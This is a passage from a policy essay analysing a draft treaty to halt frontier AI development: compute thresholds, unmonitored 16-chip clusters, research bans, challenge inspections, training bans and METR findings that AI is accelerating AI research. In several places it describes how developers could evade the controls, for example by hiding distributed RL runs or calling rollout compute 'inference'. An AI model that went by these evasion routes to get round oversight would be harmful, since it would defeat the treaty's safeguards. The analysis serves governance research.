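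Rollouts probably count as training compute when a model generates them during an RL run, because the run cannot optimize the weights without them. It is less clear whether they count if a developer first generates all the answers with a fixed model and later trains on the best ones. In the earlier iterated distillation example, generating answers took 84% of the compute in each round. The developer could call that inference and report nothing, since the training in each round took only about 10²¹ FLOP.

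The teacher's compute does not count towards the student's total. Writing examples is not training, because it leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, and the teacher's own training was a separate run that may have finished before the treaty began.

### What 16 chips can do

Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Clusters of up to 16 chips could stay where they are, unmonitored.

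In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 running at half its rated speed does about 990 trillion operations per second. In a day, 16 of them do

16 × (990 × 10¹²) × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

| Run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| s1's fine-tuning | At most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 26 minutes |
| A 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek's R1 | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 15 hours |
| Level at which approval is needed | 10²² | 7.3 days |
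| Cap on post-training | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Cap on pretraining | 10²⁴ | 2 years |

The s1 researchers used exactly 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

The longer times are likely too short for RL, where chips may reach only 5 to 20% of their rated speed. At those speeds, 10²³ FLOP would take between six months and two years. R1-Zero used 101,000 chip hours, which would take about nine months on 16 similar chips.

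Memory is a tighter limit for the largest models. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so training it at 16 bytes per parameter takes 10.7 terabytes, and 16 H100s hold only 1.28 terabytes. A developer could move some of the data to slower memory, or use a method that updates only a small part of the weights. Without these workarounds, 16 H100s could train only models with up to about 80 billion parameters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which could reduce the maximum model size further.

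Ten such clusters working together could reach 10²³ FLOP in a week. The draft would make this illegal, because it treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to perform a workload together, even over a slow connection. But it would be hard to detect, because RL can run over ordinary internet connections, as INTELLECT-2 showed. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but expects that competent adversaries might be able to hide them. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably.

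Running a model on these chips is much easier than training one. Barnett puts the top open-weight models at around one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s. If the model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and the chips reach 5% of their rated 16-bit speed, they could generate about 700 million tokens a day without breaking the treaty. That is enough for 14 attempts at AISI's long hacking tasks, using the 50 million tokens AISI allowed for each attempt.

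### The ban on research

FLOP limits restrain capability only if training methods stop improving, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, including work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered clusters, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

The draft is inconsistent about inference. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that does not change the parameters, such as prompting. Its list of restricted research mentions better training methods but not better ways to run a model. But in the notes, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would also need to cover advances in inference algorithms.

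Whether someone could publish a better scaffold would therefore depend on a more general clause restricting research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The technical body could interpret that clause broadly or change the categories, unless the United States or China vetoed the change.

A ban on scaffold research would be difficult to enforce. Governments would verify the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. This is plausible for pretraining research, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and many of them could write a scaffold.

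The technical body would also have trouble responding to a better scaffold. Scher and colleagues mention in their notes that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better. The draft lets the technical body require tests of models from declared training runs and use the results to revise the thresholds, but this clause does not clearly cover a model that nobody has trained since the treaty began. Even if the body discovered the improvement, lowering the training cap would not make the old model less capable. The body would have to restrict how people use the model, which the draft is designed to avoid.

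### What inspectors could do

In monitored data centres, the draft would let inspectors use cameras, measure power and network traffic, require companies to declare their workloads, and re-run some of those workloads. Inspectors could also limit the bandwidth between chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to permit inference while preventing training. The earlier calculation for a group of 128 chips showed that the bandwidth limit would work much better against pretraining than against RL inside a single group.

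If these methods don't provide enough assurance, the company must switch the chips off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. The treaty could therefore begin as something close to a shutdown. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for developing secure monitoring features on chips, and think fitting them to existing chips could take another one or two years. Until then, inspectors would have to monitor data centres on site, or the chips would have to stay off.

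Challenge inspections are the main tool outside declared facilities. A country must grant access to a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors can visit each country up to 20 times a year. They could catch a secret RL run that lasted months, but a fine-tuning run would usually be over before they arrived.

A challenge inspection also needs the consensus of the treaty's executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, whistleblowers or, in the end, sanctions and force.

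### Replacing the count with a yes-or-no question

A ban on every change to a model's weights would avoid much of this complexity. Inspectors would need to determine only whether a company had trained anything, because any training would be a violation. They would not have to decide whether two runs counted as one, whether RL came before or after adaptation, or how to divide a teacher model's compute among its student models. Inference-only verification suits this kind of rule.

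A training ban also prevents improvements from building on one another. A developer under a low cap can do iterated distillation and amplification in small runs, while one under a ban can still get better answers by letting the model think longer but can't train a better model on them. The gap would then be whatever people can get out of the existing weights, which may be a lot but does not grow through further training.

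A full halt still has to define which training it covers. Companies constantly retrain spam filters, recommendation systems and models that read X-rays, and few supporters of a halt want to stop all of this. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say further work should exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers. They would also let the technical body exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, in some cases above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each exemption would bring back some of the questions that a total ban avoids, because inspectors would have to check that an exempt run didn't also improve general abilities.

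A system can also learn without any change to its weights. An agent can keep notes on which approaches worked, write small programs for later use, and read both before its next task. Over thousands of tasks, these could become valuable, and a company could copy them to every instance of the model. Under the draft's definitions, the notes and programs would not be parameters, and keeping them would not be training.

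### Whether existing models can advance AI research

The case for not restricting inference depends on what existing models can do with it. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work, and they write that controls on inference would be more invasive. As of August 2025, they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They acknowledge that if a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well.

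METR's reports from November 2026 are the best public test of that premise. One of them, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), updates METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original figures, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. If the pace held for the 15 months after August 2025, a halt today would leave people with models that can handle tasks roughly 13 times as long as the August 2025 models could.

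The models are weaker at judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL has improved models most on tasks where software can check the answer, and it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. A secret research programme that relied entirely on AI might therefore waste much of its effort, although a few experienced human researchers could supply that judgement.

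METR also spent months examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In response, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier, and they now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

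Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the assessment with Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's threshold is met when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic had said it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

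These figures are uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, though half of a doubling would still be a factor of 1.4. On either estimate, using existing models seems to advance AI research substantially.

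However, a halt would make those models much less useful to researchers. Anthropic's AI agents work with human experts and can test their ideas by training models on large numbers of chips. In Tadepalli's simple model of research, cutting research compute by 99% would slow progress to about 13% of its original pace, and a developer would need 43 times as much labour to make up the difference. AI could supply some of that labour, especially if a training ban freed chips for inference. The research model was not built for such extreme cases, but its general implication is plausible because ideas about training are much less useful to researchers who can't test them.

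The exception is research on inference itself. Testing a new scaffold, prompting method or search procedure requires only inference, which both a low cap and a training ban permit. AI agents could propose thousands of variations, try them on tasks with checkable answers and keep the best. A halt that allows inference would therefore restrict this research only through the research ban. The draft is unclear about whether that ban covers such research, and the ban relies on keeping track of human researchers.

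In August 2026, Barnett still proposed to allow inference on existing systems because, he argued, they were not catastrophically dangerous. But he defines catastrophically dangerous models to include those that can substantially help develop other, directly harmful models. If METR's findings mean that current models fit this definition, his plan would require governments to monitor how people use them or verify that chips run only approved, non-dangerous models.

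It would also require monitoring even small clusters that could run such models, so the exemption for 16 chips would have to be removed. Barnett thinks containment might then be prohibitively difficult. He writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

The problem is smaller for models whose weights are still secret. METR studied research at Anthropic, which runs its own models and could monitor their use under a treaty. AI Frontiers lists preventing an intelligence explosion among the policies that on-site inspectors could help governments enforce. Those inspectors could ask what a company's AI agents were working on. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a private cluster in these ways. Much would therefore depend on whether governments acted before models with these research abilities were released or stolen.

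### How much fixed weights can still gain

Even if existing models are useful for research, the gains from running them for longer eventually level off. Ruiloba Portilla infers that a given amount of training compute limits what more inference can achieve, and that going further would take more training. If he is right, capability would rise under a training ban as people learned to use the existing models well, then plateau. Governments could leave room for that rise by starting the halt earlier, with weaker models.

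They would have to guess how large it will be. The plateaus in his data come from particular models using the methods of their time, without repeated sampling, and a better scaffold can raise those plateaus. He recommends that thresholds allow for the possible jump in capability from inference, and says it would take more research to work out how large an allowance MIRI's limits need.

The reply does make a training ban look considerably better than a low cap. A ban keeps the weights fixed, so a mistake about the plateau affects only one jump in capability, while a low cap still allows small training runs, so each jump can become the starting point for the next.

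### The costs of a stricter halt

Each stricter version has greater drawbacks. A low cap mainly affects the companies that build frontier models and their investors, and still lets a hospital adapt a small model or a university train one. A training ban would end that work unless the treaty exempted it. Existing models would also gradually go out of date, because developers could supply new facts only through the text they give a model.

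Barnett points out that a shutdown would eliminate the economic benefits of inference, and that these losses grow as businesses, armed forces and individuals come to depend on AI. Scher and colleagues treat continued access to existing models as a reason for countries to join the treaty. A treaty that took those models away would have to rely more on fear of superintelligence, or on pressure from the great powers.

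Switching chips off also provides less protection than destroying them, because a government that left the treaty could turn its chips back on and start a large training run before others had time to react. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against this because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough that the extra delay isn't clearly worth losing useful AI.

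That judgement assumes that monitoring only has to rule out training. If governments must also monitor inference, they have to examine what people ask their models to do, which threatens military secrets and the privacy of companies and ordinary users. The invasive version of a training ban then loses some of its advantage over a shutdown, since an inspector can confirm that a chip is off without reading anyone's data. A temporary shutdown of only the most capable models might be less disruptive than either. However, governments would have to agree on which models are too useful for AI research, and a capability test can show that a model has reached that level but can't prove that it hasn't.
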